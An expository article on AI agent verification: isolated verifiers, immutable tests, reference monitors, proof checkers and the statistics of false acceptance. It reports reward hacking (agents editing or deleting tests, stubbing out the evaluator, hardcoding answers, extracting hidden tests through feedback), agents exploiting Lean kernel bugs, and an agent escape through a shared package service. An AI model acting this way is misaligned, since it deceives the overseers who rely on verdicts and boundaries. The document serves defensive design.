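# Separating search from acceptance in AI agent systems: isolated verifiers and fixed test suites

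## Two jobs in an agent runtime: searching and accepting

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and change things as well as write text. The software around the model, called the agent runtime, gives it a task, carries out its commands and returns the results. Agents that write programs, mathematical proofs or prompts (instructions for another model) mostly work by trial and error. The agent makes an attempt, gets a signal about how good it is, and tries again until an attempt passes.

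That signal both guides the next attempt and determines whether the work is finished and may go into use. Many systems use one set of tests for both jobs. The alternative is to give the jobs to separate components and put the one that decides acceptance out of the agent's reach. In that design, the *generator* is the agent or model that proposes work, and a *candidate* is the work it submits, such as a program patch, a proof or a rewritten prompt. *Search guidance* is any signal the generator uses to choose its next attempt. The *acceptance gate* is the step that alone determines whether a candidate is accepted, and the *verifier* is the component that runs the checks for that step.

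### A date function with twenty tests

Suppose a function reads a typed date, such as "3 March 2024", and returns the year, month and day as numbers. Most of its twenty tests check that it returns the correct date, and a few check that it rejects impossible dates, such as 29 February 2023. Seventeen tests pass. The other three fail because the function wrongly rejects 29 February in leap years.

An agent is assigned to repair the function. It finds that the function allows February only 28 days, changes the number to 29 and runs the tests. Nineteen of the twenty now pass. The three earlier failures are gone, but a test that used to pass now fails because the function accepts 29 February 2023. The failure report shows the input, the expected refusal and the date returned instead, which is enough to work out what went wrong. The agent adds a rule that February has 29 days in every year divisible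 by four. All twenty tests pass, and the runtime accepts the repair.

The second attempt was better than the first because the report was detailed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how organisations evaluate and run such systems, lists what a useful report contains: the command that ran, the version of the candidate, the exit status (a number a program returns when it ends, zero for success), the failed check with its diagnostic, any time or memory limit the run hit, and a pointer to the full record. In Jarmak's view, a retry without new evidence of this kind is mere repetition. Experiments by Huang and colleagues in 2023 support this view. Without reliable outside feedback, models often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse, though newer models may do better.

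Guidance should also be quick and use little compute, because an agent may need it hundreds of times, and it can be wrong now and then. The agent might run only the tests about February, or ask an *LLM judge*, a language model used to score or approve work, whether the new rule looks right. A bad answer usually wastes a few attempts, but Jarmak points out that a wrong expected value or an unstable test can push one revision after another away from correct behaviour while the loop appears to converge. Even so, if the gate is sound, a badly guided search ends with no repair, which is much better than a bad repair in the program.

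No later check catches the gate's errors, which are *false acceptance* (passing a wrong candidate) and *false rejection* (failing a right one). The gate seldom runs, so it can take more time and computation, but the generator must not be able to influence it. In particular, the agent's own report that it has finished is very weak evidence that the work is correct. Jarmak describes Mehta's analysis of 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks with four models. One model submitted an answer in every run, but an outside check found that it had resolved 44 percent of the tasks. This is one author's study of a small set of tasks, so it does not establish a general failure rate.

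Unlike a good guide, a good gate also reveals little information. If the gate returned a separate verdict for each of twenty secret tests, its answer could take 2^20 forms and so carry up to 20 bits. A count of the passes could take 21 forms and carry up to about 4.4 bits, while a single yes or no carries at most one bit. More detailed reports leak information faster. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021), a survey of attacks on the automatic graders of programming contests, works through the example of a grader that reports time and memory use for each test. A submission built for the purpose could leak about 13 bits on every secret test. Because contests limit the number of submissions, a contestant could not extract the full test data this way, but could learn the sizes of the inputs and other basic characteristics. An agent allowed a thousand submissions could extract much more.

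A gate that rejects work without giving a reason also hinders honest agents, because they learn little that helps with the next attempt. The operator could provide that guidance separately by leaving the twenty date tests in the agent's workspace, to run as often as it likes, and writing ten more for the gate. These ten would be *held-out tests*, tests that never guide the search. Keeping them secret is necessary but not enough. If the gate reports which of the ten failed after every attempt, those results guide the agent's search even though it has never seen the tests.

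### Four ways to accept a wrong repair

In the simple arrangement, all twenty tests are in the folder where the agent works, and a single command both guides the search and decides acceptance. A wrong repair can be accepted because the tests changed, the report was false, the answers were known in advance, or the tests were too weak.

Changing the tests is the crudest of these. The agent deletes the test about 29 February 2023, or edits the expected result to match what the function returns. It may do this in good faith, because an agent that has misread the task may think the test is wrong. An *immutable test suite* prevents this. It consists of the tests and the settings and tools that run them, all of which the generator cannot change and which stay fixed for the whole run. The settings and tools are included because an unchanged test file proves nothing if the agent has replaced the program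 that reads it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects documented cases of agents modifying tests and of a model replacing the evaluator with a stub that accepts everything. The drawback of immutability is that a mistaken test stays mistaken until a person corrects it, and correct candidates fail in the meantime.

The candidate must also stay unchanged. If the agent tidies up its code after passing the gate, the verdict does not cover the new version. Under Jarmak's rule, any modification creates a new candidate and cancels the earlier verdict.

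Intact tests don't help if their results are reported falsely. To test the date function, the verifier has to run the agent's code. If that code shares a process or a machine with the code that checks it, it can interfere with the results. To prevent this, the candidate runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach, and something outside the sandbox judges the output. Mareš considers it hopeless to separate a submission from its checker within one process and recommends that, for ordinary tasks, all correctness checks run outside the sandbox after the submission has stopped.

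False reports can also occur without cheating. A test runner may find no tests and still return an exit status of zero. Jarmak therefore wants the verifier to check the structure of the result as well, which here would mean confirming that twenty tests ran. If the verifier itself fails, Jarmak would record an infrastructure error instead of a pass or a fail. That error blocks the candidate without counting against it and allows a rerun.

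A check can be isolated from the agent and still give unreliable results. For example, a test that the input "yesterday" gives the right date depends on the machine's clock and time zone, so a correct repair could pass in the afternoon and fail around midnight. A *hermetic* check runs only from declared inputs, in a clean environment, with no network or leftover state that could change the verdict. For the date test, a hermetic verifier would declare a fixed "today" and a fixed time zone. The term comes from software building. The documentation for Bazel, a build tool, describes a hermetic build as one that always gives the same output for the same source code and configuration. It names two ingredients: isolation from the host machine, including its installed libraries, and identification of every input by a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Some tasks depend on an outside service,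 and for those Jarmak suggests a controlled substitute or a record of the service's version and responses.

Even when a suite is immutable and the report on it is truthful, the function may contain no working date logic. The agent may have written out a list of the twenty inputs and their results, which it could do because it knew the answers. Keeping the answers secret protects against this. *Hidden data* are expected answers and unreleased test inputs, kept where neither the agent nor its code can read them. The *trusted grader* holds these data and issues the verdict, outside the agent's reach. Houlamy and colleagues call it the Oracle in SplitBench, their framework for grading coding agents. The function must receive an input before it can parse it, but the grader can withhold that input until the agent has stopped work, and can withhold the expected date throughout.

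Secrecy is the easiest of these protections to lose by accident, because feedback gradually reveals the hidden tests. The 2021 rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils, forbade contestants to extract test data through the feedback system and build solutions around those particular cases, according to the contest's scientific committee (ISC). The rule treated this as cheating only if the solution would do significantly worse on different test data. That criterion is sensible for agents too, because it depends on what the code can do rather than what its author intended.

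*Reward hacking* means satisfying a check without doing the task it stands for, and all the behaviours just described are forms of it. The last way a false acceptance can happen may involve no hacking. The agent's earlier repair involved none and got twenty passes out of twenty, but it is wrong. In the modern calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 2100 will not be. The repaired function wrongly accepts 29 February 2100, and no test covers that date.

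Separation does not solve this problem. Even if the twenty tests were locked and run in a perfect sandbox with every answer hidden, the gate would still pass the repair, and the result would look more trustworthy. Houlamy and colleagues list weak acceptance conditions among the problems their framework does not try to solve, and leave them to whoever writes each task. Held-out tests improve the odds only if whoever wrote them thought of a century year. Better tests do help. The calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, so a verifier could check the function against a trusted calendar on every one of those days and also test impossible dates. Few programs have a specification this small and exact. For the rest, Jarmak advises recording only the narrowest claim that a run supports, for instance that a candidate is eligible for the next round of testing.

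### Other checks, and what they rest on

Besides tests, a gate can use a *static checker*, which examines a candidate without running it. A type checker, for example, can establish that the date function returns either a date or a refusal for every input, but not that the date is correct. Similarly, a proof checker goes through a formal mathematical proof line by line. Because the candidate never runs, it can't tamper with the report during execution, but the checker still has to read the candidate safely.

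An *invariant monitor* watches a run and stops it if it breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on writing outside one folder. It descends from the reference monitor, the part of a secure computer system that checks every access a program attempts. An LLM judge can also serve as a gate, but it is not well suited to this because it reads material from the party it is assessing. Jarmak adds that a second model's critique is not outside evidence unless that model has access to some independent observation. However, an architecture proposal or a loosely specified change may have nothing to execute, so some kind of judgement has to suffice.

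The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be believed. For the date function, this includes the operating system that enforces the sandbox, the program that runs the tests, the code that compares dates, and the list of expected dates. Moving the gate away from the agent removes the agent's code from the trusted computing base, but it leaves the other items in place and adds the new boundary.

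### Bookkeepers, time-sharing machines and programming contests

Dividing work this way is much older than AI. Bookkeepers call it separation of duty. The employee who orders the goods does not also confirm delivery and pay the invoice, so a false entry takes two people. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, based a policy for computer systems on such commercial practices. They argued that security research had concentrated on preventing disclosure, while businesses care most about the integrity of their data. An acceptance gate needs to protect the integrity of its tests and verdict and also prevent disclosure of the answers.

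Jarmak divides ownership among an agent, a sandbox controller, and a release controller. The agent owns the proposed change. The sandbox controller owns the environment and the authority to start a run. The release controller owns whatever is downstream and changes it only after an admissible result, so the agent cannot cause a release by writing "passed" in a status field.

Computer security has a companion rule, least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, when many people shared one large machine, set it out alongside seven other design principles. Under this rule, the agent can read and edit the date function, the grader can read the candidate and the hidden dates, and the running function can read only its input. Several of the other principles also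 apply. A protection mechanism should be small enough to inspect, which favors a small trusted computing base. Its design should be open, with security resting on a specific secret such as a key. For a grader, the natural secret is the expected answers, so the grading method can be public. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also cautioned that attention to protection mechanisms alone can create false confidence in the whole system. A well-guarded suite of weak tests can have this effect.

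Today's verifiers most closely resemble the graders of programming contests. Before 1994, according to the IOI, a human evaluator sat at each competitor's computer, typed in the test data and read the output off the screen. Automatic graders replaced the evaluators and had to run programs written by people with a motive to cheat. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006), Forišek proposed that designers treat a contest system as a secure IT system from the start. University courses that mark programming exercises automatically have the same problem. Gast (2025) notes that many of them build on continuous integration services, which software teams normally use to test code from trusted colleagues, whereas a malicious student could look for the reference solution or the test cases.

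From 2010, the olympiad's tasks ran part of the grader in the same process as the contestant's code, which made tasks easier to write and fast to run. The organisers protected that part with obscure names and a secret string in the output. Mareš reports that some cheating attempts still succeeded, and concludes that a proper boundary should replace obscurity, with a narrow and well-defined interface between the sandbox and the trusted code. A separate process may be too slow for some tasks that need very rapid exchange between the grader and the submission. Mareš sketches a shared-memory scheme for these tasks, but it needs further investigation.

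An agent is harder to grade than a contestant in one respect. A contestant submits a single program for the grader to compile and run, but an agent, as Houlamy and colleagues observe, submits a modified environment, with files changed in many places, new tools installed and perhaps processes still running. The grader must therefore decide which changes count as the candidate, and leave out the rest, before running any tests.

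## Formal results on checkers and monitors

In the early 1970s the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs for it. This meant anyone with an account could attack the operating system from the inside. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, which compares each attempted access with a list of what the program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

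### Three requirements and an ordinary test run

Anderson required the mechanism to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A mechanism that programs can alter protects nothing. If some programs may bypass it, they become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. Nobody has grounds for certifying the system unless they can establish that the mechanism works in every case. Anderson did not accept attempted break-ins as a substitute for that analysis. They can prove that a flaw exists, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown. Likewise, a grader may still be exploitable even if no agent has fooled it yet.

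A Honeywell machine of the time illustrates the requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it handled input and output for the user, so the check was not always invoked. Including the operating system in the mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises had also succeeded against it.

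The simple arrangement described earlier, which keeps the tests in the agent's own workspace, has similar faults. Suppose the workspace is a container (an isolated environment on a shared machine) and the runtime accepts a candidate whenever the test command exits with status zero inside it.

The runtime runs the command before every acceptance, but nothing checks the agent's earlier writes to the test files, settings or libraries, which determine what the command does. The set-up isn't tamper-proof either. The container protects the host machine from the agent, but the tests are inside the container with the agent. The mechanism also isn't small, because the verdict depends on the shell, the language interpreter, the test framework and every installed package, including any that the agent added.

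Running the tests in a fresh container, from a copy the agent cannot write to, removes most opportunities for tampering. If releases also depend only on the test results, the check is always invoked. Size remains a problem because the container software and test framework are large and the candidate's code runs alongside them.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) offers an explanation for why weak arrangements are common. Agent runtimes acquired the functions of an operating system within about three years, but they treat the model as cooperative, whereas an operating system assumes that any program may be hostile. *AgentKernel* (2026) presents a design that assumes the agent may be hostile and puts it outside the trusted computing base, behind a reference monitor. The trusted computing base still includes the design's own kernel, three adapters, a Linux subsystem and cryptographic code, which is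 a lot to verify.

### Large search, small checker

A gate can stay small if the generator has to supply evidence that is easy to check. For example, finding factors of 8,051 may take some searching, but once the generator supplies 83 and 97, the gate can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is not prime. This check is valid no matter who found the factors or how, so the search can be arbitrarily large and unreliable.

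Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs, apply this principle to mathematics. Suppose an agent has to prove in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's formal language, and it stays fixed from then on.
2. The agent writes a proof script, a series of instructions such as "simplify this expression". It may use search programs, libraries or other models to do so.
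3. Lean's elaborator expands the script into a complete proof in a small core language. If the two numbers are 2j and 2k, the proof names j + k as the number whose double is their sum, and justifies each step of the algebra.
4. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, compares each step with fixed logical rules and confirms that the conclusion is the original statement.

If the agent reasons badly or the elaborator has a bug, the result is normally a faulty proof, which the kernel rejects. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives the kernel's size as about 5,000 lines of code, compared with millions for the elaborator, the proof-writing tools and the main library. Logicians call this division the de Bruijn criterion.

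Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), applied the same division to programs from untrusted sources. One example was the packet filter, a small program that an application installs in the operating system kernel to select the network traffic it wants. A faulty filter could damage the whole machine, so the host publishes a safety policy listing the permitted operations and the conditions for each. A program then goes through three stages.

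1. In certification, the producer compiles the program and derives its *verification condition*, a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. For an instruction that reads memory, the formula includes the claim that the address is readable. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
2. In validation, the host derives the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.
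3. In execution, the host runs the code as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

The host derives the formula itself because a valid proof of some other formula would not show that the program is safe. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either validation fails or the altered program is also safe. The producer does the difficult work, such as finding facts that hold on every pass through a loop, and may use any tool or ask a person for help. The host needs to trust only its policy and its validation software. Necula estimated that a simple version of the proof checker would take a couple of pages of code.

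The proof guarantees only that the code satisfies the policy. In Necula's example, a function adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer, but it doesn't show that the integer is the sum.

*Keel* (2026) brings the method to Linux, which lets users load small programs into the core of the system after a built-in verifier has examined them. Keel's proof checker has machine-checked proofs that it is logically sound and that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input. Its developers used the AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop those proofs, but did not have to trust either tool because Lean checked the results.

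### Placeholders in the search, none at the gate

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can search freely under such a gate. It divides textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 small tasks called gaps. In each gap, the agent must prove the next step of a solution from the facts available at that point. The original version of the benchmark uses a purpose-built language of 18 commands with its own checker, and another version uses Lean.

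In the original version, the workflow tries a lightweight automatic solver first, and then the agent looks for short proofs. After a failure, the checker returns the first command that failed and what was left to prove. The software allows another attempt only if it changes the approach or the state of the proof. When short attempts stall, the agent can split the gap into smaller ones and put placeholders, called admits, where the missing proofs belong. This lets it test the overall plan before working on the details. A placeholder may stand in for the proof of a false statement, but at this stage that only wastes time.

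A program is accepted only after the agent has replaced every placeholder with a proof and the checker has replayed the whole program from the start. The replay must exit with status zero and produce a structured record in which the proof is marked as finished and verified, with no placeholders or unfinished subgaps. A further audit checks for problems such as contradictory assumptions, from which anything could be proved.

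The solver alone closed 2,838 gaps. The agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, closed another 4,889, bringing the total to 7,727, or 29.6 percent. Xie and colleagues do not treat the remaining 18,389 as false, since a failed search is weak evidence that no proof exists. Closing a gap is also a limited result because the proof assumes the earlier steps of the solution.

The same checker thus guides the search and controls acceptance, but applies different rules to each. Its trusted computing base is larger than a proof kernel. Steps closed by an automatic solver have no lower-level proof, so the solvers for algebra, inequalities and limits must all be correct, as must a library of 514 theorems. The Lean version relies on Lean instead. Its verifier inserts the agent's proof into the original file, leaves the rest of the file unchanged, runs the check in a fresh process, and confirms that nothing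 the proof depends on contains a placeholder.

### Bugs in and around the kernel

Small checkers can also have *soundness bugs*, which let them accept proofs of false statements. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel soundness bug found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues found by AI testing, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two working exploits. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers. The project found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

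A proof kernel's good record with human users is now weaker evidence that it is sound, because agents can search for kernel bugs as well as for proofs. The remedies are to recheck each proof with an independent program, prove the kernel correct, and keep it small enough for people to inspect.

The software around the kernel can also undermine it. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) reports an audit that accepted a proof of a false statement. The audit read the proof's assumptions from the build log, which the candidate could influence. Its developers replaced it with a direct check of the proof's dependencies and added a test that plants a false assumption and requires the new check to reject it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points to a Lean feature that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which extends the trusted computing base from the kernel to the whole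 compiler.

*OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on open conjectures about integer sequences, guards against both problems. It compiles each submission in a separate, clean container, checks every part of the proof with a fresh kernel, and allows only three standard assumptions. One must still trust the kernel, the checking program around it, and the isolation of the containers.

### What a monitor can enforce

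Proof checkers examine a candidate before it runs, whereas an invariant monitor watches it run. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce if it sees each step a program is about to take and can stop the program, but knows nothing of its future. Write P(σ) for "the run σ is acceptable". A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets these conditions:

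- The rule judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If P fails for a partial run, it fails for every continuation of that run.
- If P fails for a run σ, it already fails for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.

Rules that meet all three are *safety properties*, which say that some bad thing never happens. "Never write to the test directory" is one, and a machine with two states can enforce it:

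| Current state | Next step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Anything except a write to the test directory | Running |
| Running | A write to the test directory | Stopped |
| Stopped | None allowed | Stopped |

The monitor starts in the "running" state and updates its state before each step, so it stops the agent before the write happens. A monitor with more states can record more about earlier steps. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, so the monitor must record whether the program has read one.

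The rule "the bug is eventually fixed" violates the last condition. A run that goes on forever without a fix breaks the rule, but no finite part of it does. If the agent has taken 10,000 steps without fixing the bug, it might still fix it at step 10,001, so the monitor has no grounds for stopping it. The same is true after any other number of steps.

A deadline makes the rule enforceable but doesn't ensure that the bug gets fixed. If the rule is "fixed within 200 steps", the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before it takes step 200 without a fix. In general, a monitor that immediately stops every agent satisfies every safety property, so safety rules alone cannot make an agent useful.

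An acceptance gate also enforces a safety property, namely that no candidate goes into use unless it has passed the verifier. The gate can keep out bad repairs that the verifier detects, but only the search can produce good ones.

The policy "the agent learns nothing about the hidden answers" fails the first condition. Whether an output reveals an answer depends on what the output would have been if the answer had been different, and a single run does not show this. A monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on opening the file that holds the answers.

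Schneider's result also assumes that the program cannot alter the monitor and that every relevant step reaches it, which are two of Anderson's requirements. The second is hard to meet for a rule about writes to the test directory, because the monitor must catch every way of making one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that enforcement at the level of an agent's tool calls can leave gaps. A monitor at that level might detect that the agent ran a script, but not which files the script changed. The operating system is a better place to enforce this rule because it handles the file operations themselves.

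A monitor that can only halt a program is limited to enforcing safety properties, but one that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some other rules as well.

### The errors a static checker cannot avoid

A static checker analyzes all the runs a program could have, so it can sometimes settle questions that a monitor cannot, such as whether a function always returns. But by Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no static checker or other algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. A behavioral property concerns what a program does rather than what its text looks like.

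No checker can always tell whether a date function gives the right result for every input. Suppose one could. Take any program Q and write a date function that first runs Q, ignores its output, and then reads the date correctly. This function is correct if Q eventually stops and wrong if Q runs forever, because then it never returns a date. The checker's answer would therefore tell us whether Q stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every Q.

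Every real checker for such a property must therefore pass some bad programs, refuse some good ones, or sometimes fail to answer. Type checkers mostly err by refusing good programs. For example, a typical type checker rejects the date function if one line would return text for month 13, even if an earlier line rules out month 13 and the bad line can never run. ProofGap's solvers return "unknown" for expressions they don't support. Bug-finding tools usually pass some bad programs. In a gate, refusing good programs or failing to answer is safer than passing bad ones, provided that the gate blocks the candidate when the checker gives no answer.

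The theorem still allows people to prove particular programs correct. A checker can always decide a question about a candidate's text, such as whether a patch changes any file in the test directory. It can also decide how the candidate behaves on a finite set of inputs under a time limit. For example, a verifier could run the date function on all 146,097 days of the calendar cycle and allow one second for each.

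Proof-carrying code avoids the theorem because its checker only has to determine whether a given proof establishes a given formula. The generator has the harder task of finding the proof. If it cannot find one for a correct program, the gate rejects that program.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The main objection to relying on proofs is that even a perfect kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the date function's specification requires it to accept 29 February exactly when the year is divisible by four. An agent could prove that the faulty repair described earlier meets this specification. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the function would still accept 29 February 2100. Weak or mistaken tests cause the same problem at gates that use no proofs.

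*OEIS Open* found that five of its conjectures had defective formal versions, and its checker had accepted submissions for them. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes Lean's verdict as correctness relative to the formal statement and its dependencies, so its design adds a fresh reviewer, separate from the agent that wrote the proof. In ProofGap, GPT-5.6 Sol translated the gaps into Lean, several language-model reviewers compared the translations with the textbook, and a person examined any that a reviewer had flagged. No proof checker could detect a translation error that all the reviewers missed.

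Proofs still greatly reduce how much people have to inspect. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) lists what remains to be trusted after Lean has accepted a theorem about an agent system: Lean's kernel, the formal definitions, and the declared assumptions about the real system. A reviewer doesn't need to read the proof, which may be thousands of lines long, or know how the agent found it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* builds on this by having independent reviewers approve each specification and then freezing it, so that the agents writing the code cannot weaken it.

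The reply is strongest in mathematics, where a long proof can support a one-line statement. It is weaker for software, because a full specification of a large program can itself be very long, and some requirements have no agreed formal version. Reviewers then have nearly as much to read as before, although a frozen specification still prevents the agent from changing the goal.

### The case for applying these principles to agents

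*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu et al., 2026) argues that agents need the protections that operating systems use against hostile programs. It treats the model as an untrusted component, however it was trained. The surrounding system should enforce the rules on the model's actions through a reference monitor that the model cannot alter or bypass. This covers outside manipulation, honest mistakes and misaligned goals, because the monitor blocks forbidden actions regardless of why the agent attempts them.

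Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks on agent products and identified the security principles each one violated. All eleven involved information flowing where it should not have gone. Three involved incomplete mediation, meaning that some requests escaped the check, and two involved tampering with trusted components. One coding agent asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but missed one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers classified the attacks afterwards and did not rebuild the products to see whether the attacks would fail.

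They also explain why a second language model makes a poor reference monitor. Engineers can in principle verify a conventional monitor against an exact specification, but a language model has no such specification. Its behaviour can also vary from run to run, and an attacker can craft inputs to mislead it. They accept that models can help plan and interpret requests, as long as an independent mechanism authorises protected actions.

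Critics reply that a capable enough agent will escape any enclosure, and cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the escape to incomplete mediation. The restrictions blocked direct connections, but a shared package service could still make outside requests on the agents' behalf. They argue that the remedy is a better boundary, though they concede that one is hard to build around large, general-purpose services. Their explanation fits the incident, but it doesn't show that anyone can find every such gap in advance.

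Writing the rules is the hardest problem these results leave open. The meaning of an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context, and no formal language defines "sensitive" for every task. If a model translates the instruction into a formal policy, the monitor will enforce that policy, including any mistakes in the translation.

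## The statistics of searching against a gate

As the date function showed, even a tamper-proof gate can pass a wrong repair. An agent that keeps submitting work until something passes creates many chances for this to happen.

### How false acceptances add up

Let e be the gate's false acceptance rate, the chance that it passes a given wrong candidate. It rejects n independent wrong candidates in a row with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one false acceptance in n wrong attempts is

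1 − (1 − e)^n

With e = 1 percent, this comes to 63 percent at n = 100 and 95 percent at n = 300. The problem is largely absent for proof checkers because their e is close to zero unless they have bugs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, notes that unit tests are less comprehensive and can both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones.

In most searches some attempts are correct, and the run stops at the first candidate the gate accepts. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, and s the chance that the gate accepts a correct one. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

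- The gate accepts a correct candidate, with probability ps.
- The gate accepts a wrong candidate, with probability (1 − p)e.
- The gate rejects the candidate, and the agent tries again.

Rejections only delay the result. The chance that the first accepted candidate is wrong is therefore the share of wrong candidates among all acceptances:

(1 − p)e / (ps + (1 − p)e)

Suppose 2 percent of attempts are correct, and the gate accepts 95 percent of correct attempts and 1 percent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the gate would accept 190 of the 200 correct ones and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones. So 98 of the 288 accepted attempts, or 34 percent, would be wrong.

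Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for searches with a limited number of attempts. For one generator, the chance of ending with a correct candidate is the share of acceptances that are correct (here 66 percent) times the chance that the gate accepts anything at all. The same rates give these results:

| Attempts allowed | Nothing accepted | Correct candidate accepted | Wrong candidate accepted |
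|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 5% | 62% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 66% | 34% |

A larger budget turns harmless failures into acceptances, but a third of those acceptances are wrong at every budget. Only a better generator or a better gate lowers that share. To lower it to 5 percent in this example, e would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

A stricter gate can be worthwhile even if it rejects more correct candidates. If it cut e tenfold but rejected half of the correct candidates now accepted, the share of acceptances that are wrong would fall from 34 to 9 percent, though the agent would need more attempts. This trade fails when attempts are scarce. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found that filtering an agent's only attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to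 25.1 percent.

### Hard tasks and strong generators

The result depends heavily on how hard the task is. The same gate's first acceptance is wrong 1 percent of the time if half of all attempts are correct, but 91 percent of the time if one attempt in a thousand is correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models attempt short programming problems repeatedly, without feedback. They accepted the programs that passed the benchmark's original unit tests, then rechecked them with a much larger suite. The accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. In many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one.

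They also penalized errors. A correct program earned 1 point, and a false acceptance lost between 0 and 8 points. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts to allow was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero.

The formula for a single task does not predict such a low optimal number of attempts. With the rates in the table, an acceptance is worth 0.66 minus 0.34 times the penalty for an error, so it is best either to keep trying indefinitely or never to start. The low optimum arises because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 50 are easy (half of all attempts are correct) and 50 are impossible for this model. On the first attempt, the gate accepts about 24 correct candidates and fewer than one wrong one. By the tenth, almost all the easy tasks are finished, and the gate accepts about seven wrong candidates for every correct one.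 A low limit on attempts therefore ends work on the remaining tasks once acceptances have become less reliable.

The rate e also varies with the generator. Across 17 models on the HumanEval programming problems, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. These are old models, so the exact figures won't carry over to current ones.

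This result is consistent with the finding about weaker models because one study divides by wrong programs and the other by accepted programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass, about 3 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass, about 12 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. The weak model's figure is higher because it writes many more wrong programs, even though a smaller share of them pass.

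An operator who measures a gate's error rate with one model therefore can't assume the same rate for the next. If the verifier gives a score, the operator can adjust the passing threshold for each model, but ordinary pass-or-fail tests have no such threshold. In Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models on mathematics problems, the stronger model's advantage in getting wrong answers past reward models (models trained to score answers) disappeared after this kind of adjustment.

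### When attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − e)^n can overestimate the risk of a false acceptance. Suppose e averages 1 percent because one task in a hundred has tests that pass anything, while the tests for the other 99 are perfect. Three hundred attempts at one randomly chosen task can then produce a false acceptance only if that task is the badly tested one, so the risk is 1 percent rather than the 95 percent the formula gives.

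Successes cluster in the same way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in 27 percent of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. Iyengar calculates from each problem's measured success rate that ten attempts would solve only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Verifiers can repeat their mistakes too. In the same study, a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. Extra votes make the accepted set less accurate whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger percentage than true ones, as they did here. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the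 judges' errors were less uniform and nine votes helped.

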